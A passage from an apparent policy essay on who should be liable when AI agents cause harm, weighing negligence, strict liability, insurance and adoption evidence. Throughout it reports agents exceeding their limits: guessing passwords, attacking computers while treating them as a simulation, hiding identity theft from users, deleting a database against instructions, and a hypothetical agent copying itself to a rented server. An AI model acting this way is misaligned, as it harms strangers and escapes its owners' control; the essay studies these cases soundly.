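The travel agency would face more legal risk if its staff had noticed the agent getting past passwords and kept using it. A rule based on intent therefore gives companies some reason not to look closely at what their agents do, although courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Negligence doesn't require intent, but the hotel would have to prove that one of the three companies failed to take reasonable care and that a break-in was a foreseeable result. Foreseeability is getting easier to prove, because every publicised break-in makes it harder for the next company to argue that it couldn't have expected one. In July 2026, Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm's advice to clients, described agents that exceed their limits as a foreseeable legal risk. In November, California sued OpenAI and called the attack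 on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

Carelessness is harder to prove because there are few settled norms for what a careful AI developer does. The hotel might have to show which test or filter would have stopped the agent, and most of the evidence is on the developer's computers. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself. If a driverless car runs a red light, for example, a judge needn't inspect its software. A judge could likewise infer that something was wrong with an agent that guesses passwords, but that wouldn't show which of the three companies was at fault.

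The hotel's case also has weaknesses. A court might reduce its damages because it left the default password in place. Courts are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, so the hotel's claim could depend largely on whether a corrupted database counts as damaged property.

The hotel could sue the software firm or the developer under product liability even though it bought nothing from them, because the rule protects bystanders as well as buyers. It would have to persuade the court that an AI agent is a product rather than a service, and then prove that the agent was defective. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. This is very close to asking whether the developer was careless, so strict product liability may help the hotel less than its name suggests.

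Agency law, the body of rules on acting for someone else, makes a principal liable for what it authorised. The travel agency didn't authorise the break-in, and the rule that makes employers liable doesn't clearly apply, because its software isn't an employee. But it could become liable afterwards through ratification. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, another law firm's guide, explains that under this doctrine a court may treat a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act as having authorised it. The travel agency may therefore be liable for the break-in if it learns how its agent got the room rates and keeps using them.

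*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines agency law with the economic theory of the principal-agent problem, which concerns what goes wrong when one party delegates work to another with different goals and information. The theory fits the travel agency's position well. The travel agency knew much less than the agent about how the agent was getting the rates, and watching every step would have defeated the purpose of having an agent. This explains why the travel agency didn't prevent the break-in, but not who should pay for it.

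The three companies will also have contracts with one another. The developer's contract might cap its liability at a year's fees, and the software firm's might make the travel agency responsible for everything the agent does. The hotel never agreed to these terms, so they can't take away its claim, but they affect which company finally bears the loss. If a court orders the software firm to pay the $80,000, the firm may be able to recover it from the travel agency, even though the agency had no way of detecting the flaw.

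Finally, a state could use consumer protection law, as California is doing against OpenAI. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responds that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

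California's approach targets the company's own statements and practices, so it avoids the question of what an agent intended. But it would do little for the hotel, because the state is seeking changes to the company's practices and the surrender of profits, not compensation for a victim, and an attorney general is unlikely to pursue an $80,000 loss. *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could have brought its own claim but chose not to.

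### What courts have decided so far

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents address who pays when a rogue agent causes harm or how careful its developer has to be. The best-known rulings are about what AI systems write, and they have gone against the companies that use those systems.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued that users can check the summaries and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and treated the summaries as Google's own expression (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A traditional search engine points to other people's words, whereas an AI summary is new text.

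Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of Google's AI summaries contained mistakes, and estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That estimate assumes every Google search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower. Still, if even a tiny fraction of these mistakes defame or injure someone, Google could face many claims. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is already suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

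Schneier also concludes from the Air Canada chatbot case that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

A ruling in *Mobley v. Workday* suggests that suppliers may be liable too. Workday sells employers software that screens job applicants. A federal court in California allowed discrimination claims against it to proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit considers this significant because it could extend liability beyond the company that deploys an AI tool. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

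By analogy, the German ruling might make the travel agency responsible for the break-in, and *Mobley* might make the software firm responsible too. The analogy is imperfect because the companies in the court cases were using AI for the task in which it went wrong. Google wanted summaries, and Air Canada wanted its chatbot to answer customers. The travel agency wanted room rates, not a break-in, so a court could reasonably treat its case differently.

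### Can judges fill the gaps?

The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that existing law is enough. In *The Case for AI Liability*, he imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business (Weil, 2025). The agent sends out phishing emails and steals people's identities, but hides this so well that a careful user wouldn't notice, so the user isn't negligent. To win against the developer, the victims would have to identify a particular precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it and leave the victims with nobody to hold liable, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

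Other scholars have more confidence in ordinary tort law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common view that opaque and unpredictable AI models make the existing rules inadequate, arguing that courts already assign blame for human decisions, which are imperfect too. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises him as calling for targeted refinements, not an overhaul. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that negligence can push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

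These scholars disagree less than they seem to. Negligence law may well be adequate when a company is careless, but in Weil's example nobody was careless. Victims in such cases often get no compensation even when no AI is involved. For instance, a pedestrian hit by a careful driver may have no claim.

There is a good reason to treat agents differently, though. When a human employee steals identities, the victims can at least sue the employee. If the business replaces that employee with an agent, the victims have one fewer party to sue.

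Judges could impose strict liability by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Porcaro argues for this approach in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous*. But Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Courts also tend to reserve the category for uncommon activities. Using AI is now very common, though only a few companies train the most advanced models.

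### A $10,000 safeguard

Strict liability and negligence can lead a company to take the same precautions but still have different effects. Suppose a developer's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing strangers a $1,000,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $20,000 a year. A safeguard costing $10,000 a year would reduce the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $5,000. Leaving out the safeguard is negligent because it would save $15,000 a year, more than it costs. Judge Learned Hand used this kind of comparison in 1947, when he weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

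| Rule | Developer's choice | Developer's expected yearly cost | Victims' expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No safeguard | $20,000 | $0 |
| Negligence | Safeguard | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Strict liability | No safeguard | $20,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | Safeguard | $15,000 | $0 |

Under either rule, the developer saves money by installing the safeguard, but the remaining $5,000 falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability.

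This affects whether the developer sells the agent. Suppose the agent earns $12,000 a year before these costs. Under negligence, the developer would keep $2,000, so it would sell the agent even though the safeguard and the remaining risk together cost $15,000, more than the agent earns. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $3,000, so it would withdraw the agent or wait to sell it until it was safer.

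Strict liability can also lead developers to withdraw agents whose benefits exceed their costs. If the same agent also gave other people $5,000 of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, it would be worth $17,000 and cost $15,000. The country would be better off with it, but the developer would still lose money and withdraw it.

Weil also expects negligence law to miss some worthwhile precautions, because courts ask a narrow set of questions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, Weil expects courts to ask whether AI companies followed established safety practices, but not whether they should have built such a system at all.

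Suppose the developer could spend another $2,000 a year on a redesign that reduces the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, saving $4,000 in expected losses. If courts don't consider the redesign part of reasonable care, a developer that is liable only for negligence has no financial reason to pay for it. A strictly liable developer does, even if courts don't know the redesign exists.

The choice of rule matters most for strangers such as the hotel. If an agent keeps harming its own users, they can switch to a competitor, so the developer has some reason to protect them anyway. The hotel never chose the agent, so it can't put pressure on the developer by switching.

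### Who should pay?

Weil wants the developer to pay when nobody else is at fault, and he helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, on this principle. Under the bill, the hotel would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the travel agency nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. If the tort requires a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had the state of mind the court would infer from the same conduct by a human, unless the developer rebutted this.

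Read literally, the bill could have the odd effect of shifting more liability from developers to users as agents break into computers more often, because users could more easily foresee the break-ins. A travel agency could have said in 2025 that it had no idea an agent might do this, but it will find that much harder in 2027.

Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Hendrycks for *Lawfare*, objects that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability rules to AI consistently, and that different state rules would burden small developers. Weil replies that strict liability rules would vary less between states because they don't tell companies which precautions to take. This is largely right, but states could still differ on damages or on who counts as the developer.

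*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares strict liability for AI to the rule for tigers, whose owners must pay if the animal hurts someone, whatever precautions they took. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The comparison is weakest for open-source models, because anyone can copy and modify them after release, and the developer can't take them back.

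Schneier would hold the deployer liable, which decides the agent's job and how much access it gets. The travel agency could have limited its agent to websites that allow automated searches. But it couldn't have retrained the model, which may have been the only reliable way to stop the agent from guessing passwords. Lior thinks leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that companies that host or deploy a model should bear some of it if their choices contributed to the harm.

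A less drastic change would be to relax the test for foreseeability. A court could ask whether the developer should have foreseen some kind of unauthorised access, rather than this agent guessing this hotel's password. Tort law already tends to require only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, so judges could do this without new legislation. The hotel would still have to prove that someone was careless.

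Congress could instead exempt developers from lawsuits if they meet a published standard. If the standard required the $10,000 safeguard, the result would be much like negligence, but with less doubt about what the law requires. The developer would have no reason to pay for the $2,000 redesign unless the standard required that too. If the standard was weak or out of date, victims would bear the losses it failed to prevent. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), suggests exploring combinations of approaches. For example, a law could exempt developers who meet the standard from punitive damages but still make them compensate victims.

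Members of Congress have proposed both fault-based and strict liability. Stanciuc reports that one bill would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, while another would hold developers liable even if they took reasonable care.

### Which agent did it?

All of these rules depend on finding out whose agent caused the harm. *How to Count AIs* imagines a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's wifi without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

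Every liability rule is weaker when victims can't reliably identify the responsible developer. If they can trace the harm to the right developer only 40% of the time, a developer that leaves out the $10,000 safeguard expects to pay $8,000 a year, so omitting it saves money.

If victims succeed 60% of the time, the developer has a stronger reason to install the safeguard under negligence than under strict liability. Leaving it out costs $12,000 under either rule. Installing it costs $10,000 under negligence, because a careful developer owes victims nothing, but $13,000 under strict liability, because the developer still pays for some accidents. But victims don't have to prove carelessness under strict liability, so they should win more often.

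*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an agent's action to a responsible human, much as banks must identify their customers, and the Strategy's identifiers are meant to provide it. "Thick" identity identifies the agent itself as something with stable goals that the law could penalise directly. The paper argues that the law needs both, because even a careful owner often can't predict or prevent what an agent does. If a Walmart employee murdered people, few would be satisfied with a law that could punish only Walmart.

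It proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own but AIs run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A secure digital certificate would show which A-corp had made each decision, and registered human owners would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

The A-corp would own the money and computing power that its AIs need for their goals, so paying damages would make those goals harder to reach. The AIs in charge would therefore have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with AIs they could trust. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would lose their money and disappear. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like agents that have coherent goals and respond to legal penalties.

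This is an ingenious answer to the objection that an AI agent has nothing to lose, but it wouldn't help the hotel much. An agent can guess a password without the certificate it needs to sign a contract, so investigators would have to trace the break-in some other way. Penalties also work only if the agent believes they are real. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real computers while treating them as part of a simulation, and a threat to its bank balance might not have stopped it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear a gradual loss of human control, are also unlikely to want AIs managing companies and property.

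Some agents may have no owner. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent that gets control of its own money, rents a server and copies itself there. Nobody has documented such a case, but he thinks current technology would allow it. An identifier would help only if the agent kept it. If investigators couldn't find out who had started the agent, anyone it harmed would have nobody to sue.

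### When the company can't pay

Even if the hotel finds the right company and wins, the company may not have the money to pay. A company that can't pay in full also has less reason to be careful. Suppose the developer in the safeguard example has only $200,000. It can't lose more than that, so a 2% chance of a $1,000,000 claim costs it only $4,000 a year on average. It won't spend $10,000 on the safeguard under either negligence or strict liability.

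The problem also affects larger companies. Kahn reports that the chatbot company Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Victims who win damages against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors. A large developer could easily pay the hotel's $80,000, but perhaps not for the damage from an attack that shut down hospitals or banks across a country.

One remedy is to require insurance. If the developer had to insure the full $1,000,000, an insurer would charge at least $20,000 a year without the safeguard but perhaps a little over $5,000 with it. The developer would save about $15,000 in premiums by spending $10,000, so it would install the safeguard even though it couldn't pay a large claim itself.

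This works only if the insurer can tell how risky an agent is. Li argues in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, written for actuaries, that this is still difficult. He describes how OpenClaw, the open-source agent, deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. It was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why, because it left few records and might not do the same thing twice. An insurer that can't tell safe agents from dangerous ones has to charge about the same for all of them, so the developer saves nothing on its premium by installing the safeguard.

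An insurer might also exclude AI from its policies. If the travel agency's business insurance had such an exclusion, the agency would have to pay for the hotel's loss itself, and it might not find this out until after the break-in. A legal requirement to buy cover would then stop some companies from using agents, unless insurers agreed to sell it or the government insured part of the risk. The requirement also wouldn't help when owners ignored it, and those owners may be the most likely to cause harm and the least able to pay.

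## Does clearer law speed up adoption?

If the travel agency found out that its insurance excluded AI, it might stop using its AI agent. One such decision makes no difference to a country's strength, so the competitiveness argument works only if many businesses are holding back for similar reasons and clearer law would change their minds.

Surveys give some idea of why businesses hold back from using AI agents. It is harder to tell whether clearer law would speed up adoption, because agent law is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. The closest evidence comes from older technologies whose liability rules changed or varied, such as medical implants, light aircraft and payment cards.

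### How widely do businesses use AI agents?

Official American figures count all AI use together, so a business that writes its adverts with a chatbot counts the same as one whose agent places orders. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. By December 2026, Fortune was reporting a Census figure of about a quarter.

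Large firms are more likely to use AI, so these percentages understate how many people work somewhere that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), reports that weighting each firm by the size of its workforce raises the share at the turn of the year from 18% to 32%. It finds the highest rates of use in information, finance and professional services.

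Growth in adoption is harder to measure because survey questions change. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A plumber who uses AI only for invoices might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The European Union has a longer series, in which business use rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025 (data.europa.eu), though the 2025 survey also added an eighth AI technology to its list.

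Workers report more use than their employers do. Gallup (2026) found in August that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* put the first figure at 50% in February and 46% the quarter before.

The best recent figures on agent adoption come from a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in some part of its work, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These levels are probably too high for the economy as a whole, since nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, several times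 the Census rate.

So use has grown quickly without much law written for agents. This counts against the view that businesses are waiting for such a law, but doesn't refute it, because use might have grown faster with clear rules. The lack of growth at smaller organisations fits the Strategy's claim that insurance would broaden participation, though they may equally lack people who can set up an agent.

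### What reasons do businesses give?

In a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, 63% of North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months said it wasn't applicable to them, Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*. About 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI and about 22% cited privacy or security, while 7% cited cost and 6% cited a lack of skilled workers. Businesses could choose several answers.

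North Carolina is close to the national average in the share of businesses that use AI and the share that plan to. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 56% have no plans to use it, and roughly 35% of all businesses in the state think AI is irrelevant to them. A liability law would not speed up adoption among businesses that see no use for an agent.

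European surveys, which cover liability almost directly, seem to find the opposite. Luxembourg's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (STATEC, 2025) lists "lack of clarity about the legal consequences" as a reason for not using AI, with liability for damage as its example. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports that 53.61% of the EU firms that answered this question in 2025 chose that reason. Only a lack of expertise ranked higher, at 70.31%. Data protection was close behind at 52.72%, and only 17.79% said AI wasn't useful to them.

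Most of the disagreement comes from which firms are asked. Out of every 100 EU firms with at least ten workers, about 20 use AI, 11 have considered it but don't use it, and 69 have never considered it. The European survey asks only the 11 why they don't use AI. About eight of them cite a lack of expertise and six cite legal doubt. Many of the 69 would presumably give the same answer as the businesses in North Carolina if asked.

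Even if clearer law persuaded all six firms in every hundred that cite legal doubt, use would rise only from 20% to 26%. Most of those six probably have other problems too. About eight of the 11 lack expertise, so at most about three can have legal doubts without also lacking expertise. Clearer law would therefore add at most about three firms in every hundred, unless the others also gained the expertise.

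That limit applies only to firms starting to use AI. A bank that already has a chatbot counts as a user, even if legal doubt keeps it from letting an agent make payments. Some of the 69 might also start to consider AI if an insurer offered to cover it. So the gain could be larger than three in a hundred, but the surveys provide no evidence that it would be.

Smaller European firms also don't worry about the law more than large ones. Among German firms that had considered AI but didn't use it in 2024, 58% of those with 10 to 49 workers cited legal doubt, as did 58% of those with 250 or more, according to Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025). The pattern is similar in the EU, where 7.51% of medium-sized firms and 8.12% of large ones cited it in 2025, according to Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI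 tools* (2026). The EU figures are far lower because they are shares of a much larger group of firms. If fear of lawsuits were keeping small firms from using AI, one would expect them to mention it more often than large firms do.

### Do agents raise different worries?

Most of these surveys cover all kinds of AI, including software that sorts photographs. An agent that spends money or deletes files can do more damage than such software, so liability might matter more for agents.

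McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026 and asked specifically about agents. Nearly two-thirds of respondents cited security and risk as the top barrier to scaling up agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. The respondents worked on AI governance, risk management or investment, so many of them had a professional interest in risk.

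The ranking also depends on how a survey groups the answers. A manager who fears a lawsuit over an agent's mistake could reasonably choose "security and risk", so that answer may include some worry about liability. Another McKinsey survey, described in *Building the AI-powered organization*, combined regulatory, ethical and legal risk into one category, which was among the top barriers to AI.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards body NIST, has also said that worries about agent security "hinder adoption today". The America First Policy Institute quotes this statement and applies it to government agencies in particular. It also describes an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 although its user had told it not to.

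The survey answers about security and the institute's report both support making agents safer more than they support clarifying liability. Security standards might make agents safer sooner than years of lawsuits would.

TechRadar's *You could be responsible for what your AI does* reported in November 2026 that one in seven Britons feared an AI agent could get them into legal trouble, and that many would blame the agent's designer. That is a substantial minority, but people often use things that worry them, and the figure doesn't show how many would use an agent if the law protected them.

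### Are these the real reasons?

A business that decides against an AI agent because of legal doubt may give a survey a different reason. The restaurant chain in the earlier example kept its clerk only because it didn't know who would pay for an agent's mistakes, but its manager might truthfully answer that the agent costs too much or isn't useful.

Businesses can also overstate how much unclear law holds them back, because it gives managers a respectable excuse for not having tried an agent. Nor do businesses always understand their own motives or prospects. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which TechInformed summarises, found that early adopters' reasons for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries.

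Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether AI use is lower where legal doubt is greater, using data on 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. They grouped firms' reasons for not using AI into cost; legal, ethical and privacy concerns; and "mismatch", which covers missing skills, poor data, incompatible systems and a lack of usefulness. They then compared the share of firms using at least three AI technologies, allowing for differences between countries and between industries.

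From 2021 to 2024, industries with more legal, ethical and privacy concerns used less AI. A rise of one standard deviation in these concerns was associated with a fall of 0.16 standard deviations in use, while mismatch had no clear effect. In 2025, mismatch was associated with a fall of 0.27 standard deviations in use, and these concerns no longer had a significant effect.

Cette and colleagues suggest that firms normally worry first about whether they are allowed to use a new technology, and later about whether they are able to. If so, legal doubt might matter more for agents today than for AI in general, since agents are newer. This is the most encouraging reading for the Strategy, but it is a guess about agents based on older kinds of AI.

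Clearer law doesn't seem to have caused the change. More firms mentioned legal doubt in 2025 than in 2021, and they adopted AI anyway. Firms may complain more as they learn more about AI. Denmark and Finland are among Europe's heaviest users, yet Markeviciute found that medium-sized firms there were unusually likely to report a lack of expertise. The study can't separate legal doubt from worries about ethics and privacy, because the same industries tend to report all of them.

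The same study found that countries with heavier regulation of digital markets had lower AI use in their more digital industries, but Cette and colleagues call this result only indicative because the countries' rules differed so little. This regulation covers areas such as competition and access to data, so the result is of little use for judging the effects of liability law. Strict rules on hiring and firing were more clearly associated with low AI use, especially in industries where workers often change jobs. A government that cared only about increasing AI use in its economy might do better to start with employment law than with agent law.

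Many people in business blame European regulation for Europe's lag behind the United States. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* attributes some of the lag to regulation, but more of it to scarce skills and a lack of investment. Its emphasis on skills is consistent with the 2025 survey results and with Ding's view that adoption depends heavily on having enough engineers.

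### When older technologies got new liability rules

Researchers have studied liability and technology for decades, and both sides of the debate about AI can find a favorable case. The cases support different policies because some laws increased liability, some limited it, and others mainly settled who would pay.

| Case | Effect on liability | Similar rule for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturers in the 1980s | Higher for makers in some industries than in others | Strict liability for developers |
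| Medical implants, around 1990 | Raised the risk for suppliers of materials | Liability for companies that supply the underlying model |
| State limits on malpractice claims | Reduced it for doctors and hospitals | A limit on what deployers must pay |
| Light aircraft, 1994 | Ended it for makers of old aircraft | A time limit on suits against developers |
| Nuclear power, 1957 | Capped the total and put the cost on operators | Compulsory insurance with a cap |
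| Credit cards, 1970 | Moved most fraud losses from customers to card issuers | A small limit on what an agent's user can lose |

### Raising liability

W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. When these costs were low or moderate, firms with higher costs tended to spend more on research and introduce more new products. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research would spend 2.3%. Where liability costs were very high, the effect became negative.

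This makes sense if firms first respond to lawsuits by redesigning their products and give up only when no affordable design would be safe enough. It helps the case for making developers bear some liability, and it suggests that the amount matters more than whether there is any. Nobody knows where the turning point would be for AI agents.

Medical implants show what can happen past that point. In the 1980s, DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from selling a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then largely stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, which hurt companies that the lawsuits weren't about.

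*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices. The suppliers' patenting of new materials didn't change significantly, since implants were a tiny part of their business. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protects suppliers of implant materials from most such claims.

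The developer of the model behind an agent could be in DuPont's position. Suppose it earns $300 a year from a small firm that makes agents for dental surgeries, and one bad booking or lost patient record could lead to a claim of $100,000. If courts often let claimants collect from the developer instead of the small firm, the developer might refuse to supply firms that make dental software. The comparison has limits, because Teflon was an ordinary material and DuPont hadn't designed the implant, whereas a model largely determines how an agent behaves. It is still a good reason to consider which company pays, as well as how much.

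### Limiting liability

In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found an exception to the expectation that lower liability encourages new technology. Many American states have limited the damages patients can recover from doctors and hospitals. On average, these laws were associated with a significant fall in patents for medical devices, and the fall was greatest in the fields where patients sued doctors most often. A likely explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that make mistakes less likely, so inventors have less reason to develop such devices when that fear recedes.

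Here the law protected the users of a technology, not its makers. By analogy, a travel agency that is liable for its AI agent's break-ins has reason to pay for software that prevents them. If a law protected the agency from that liability, the agency might buy more agents but less of that software.

People who want to protect manufacturers from liability often cite light aircraft. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, some over aircraft that were decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the manufacturer once a small aircraft was 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making light piston-engined aircraft in 1986, started again, and by 2000 the industry was shipping about 2,800 aircraft a year.

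The law probably contributed to the recovery, because Cessna had said it would resume production if Congress passed it. But the economy was also booming in the late 1990s, and shipments remained far below those of the 1970s. Lawsuits can't have been the only reason for the earlier decline, since fuel had become expensive and buyers could choose from a large stock of used aircraft.

Fewer lawsuits also didn't make flying more dangerous. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft turned 18 and its owners and pilots could no longer sue the maker, apparently because they took more care. Taking more care works when the user can prevent the accident, as a pilot can by inspecting the engine and staying on the ground in bad weather. But a restaurant chain can't inspect an AI model, and a stranger whose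 computer an agent attacks can't do anything to prevent it.

### Settling who pays

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for nuclear accidents and settled who would pay. Reactor makers had told Congress they wouldn't risk their companies on nuclear power without protection. Under the act, operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, initially $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Victims could recover no more than the combined amount. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool that all reactor owners would pay into after an accident, and the total now exceeds $16 billion. Victims are paid from these funds no matter which company was at fault, so they don't have to work out whether the operator or a supplier made the mistake.

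The American nuclear power industry might not have started without the Price-Anderson Act, which capped its liability for accidents, although the main evidence is what companies said when they were asking for the act. The act wasn't enough to keep the industry growing. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, even though the cap stayed in place, because high construction costs mattered more.

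Economists disagree about how much the nuclear liability cap is worth. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it saved each reactor about $22 million a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) put it at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of the electricity. The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of a disaster worse than any the United States has had. Anyone trying to price a liability cap for AI developers would have the same difficulty and less experience to draw on.

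Credit cards are the closest match to the Strategy's reasoning about trust. In 1970, Congress limited a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50 and left the issuer to bear the rest. Customers no longer had to worry about losing large sums to a thief, and issuers had a reason to catch thieves. In Federal Reserve surveys, the share of American households with a bank credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 68% in 1998.

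It is hard to tell whether the $50 limit sped up card adoption, because the rule applied to the whole country at once and there is no group of Americans without it to compare. Computers also made it much quicker to approve a payment, and more shops accepted cards as more customers carried them. The same law banned banks from posting cards to people who hadn't asked for them, which must have slowed adoption somewhat.

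There is better evidence that this kind of rule improves security. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), compare disputes over cash machines in the United States and Britain. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove the customer was wrong or lying. British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer to prove otherwise. The British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who could dismiss complaints grew careless.

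A similar rule for agents might limit a customer's loss to $50 when an agent makes a purchase she didn't authorise. It would suit shopping agents, since the sums are small and the company running the agent can see many transactions. It would help the hotel with the corrupted database less, because the card rule protects a customer from losses on her own account but doesn't cover losses to strangers.

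### From implants and aircraft to agents

The older studies mostly measure invention, through patents and research spending, while the Strategy's argument is about how widely a country uses AI. A law could lead to many new patents for safer agents even if the restaurant chain kept its human clerk. The aircraft figures come closer to measuring adoption, since customers bought those aircraft, but they lack a good comparison group.

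Agents also change much faster than jaw implants or aircraft. Cessna could plan around an 18-year limit, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. Banks can absorb card fraud cheaply because it mostly consists of many small, separate thefts, whereas agents that share a model can all fail at once.

Researchers can't test this directly until some states adopt clear liability rules for agents and others don't. They could then compare the growth of AI use in the two groups, as Galasso and Luo did with malpractice laws. The Census survey would be an obvious source of data. Bonney and colleagues had about 117,000 responses from around 10% of the businesses approached, an average of roughly 2,300 per state.

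That may not be enough to detect the effect of a state's law. With use at about 20%, chance could make the change in one state differ from the change in a neighbour by about 3.3 percentage points, at the usual 95% level. Using all the other states as the comparison would reduce this to about 2.3 points. The European answers suggested that clearer law by itself would raise use by at most about three points, so even the largest plausible effect would be hard to detect. Researchers might learn more from insurers, who should adjust their prices and exclusions to a new liability rule well before other firms change how they operate.

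## What have governments done, and was competitiveness the reason?

There is little to compare yet between states that have clear liability rules for agents and states that don't. By early December 2026, a few American states had barred one defense for companies whose AI causes harm, new EU rules on defective software were days from taking effect, and Congress had passed none of its many bills on agents. American politicians who brought up competition with China mostly did so to argue against new rules. The European Commission argued that liability law would help companies adopt AI, but later withdrew its proposal during a campaign to make Europe more competitive.

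### State law in America

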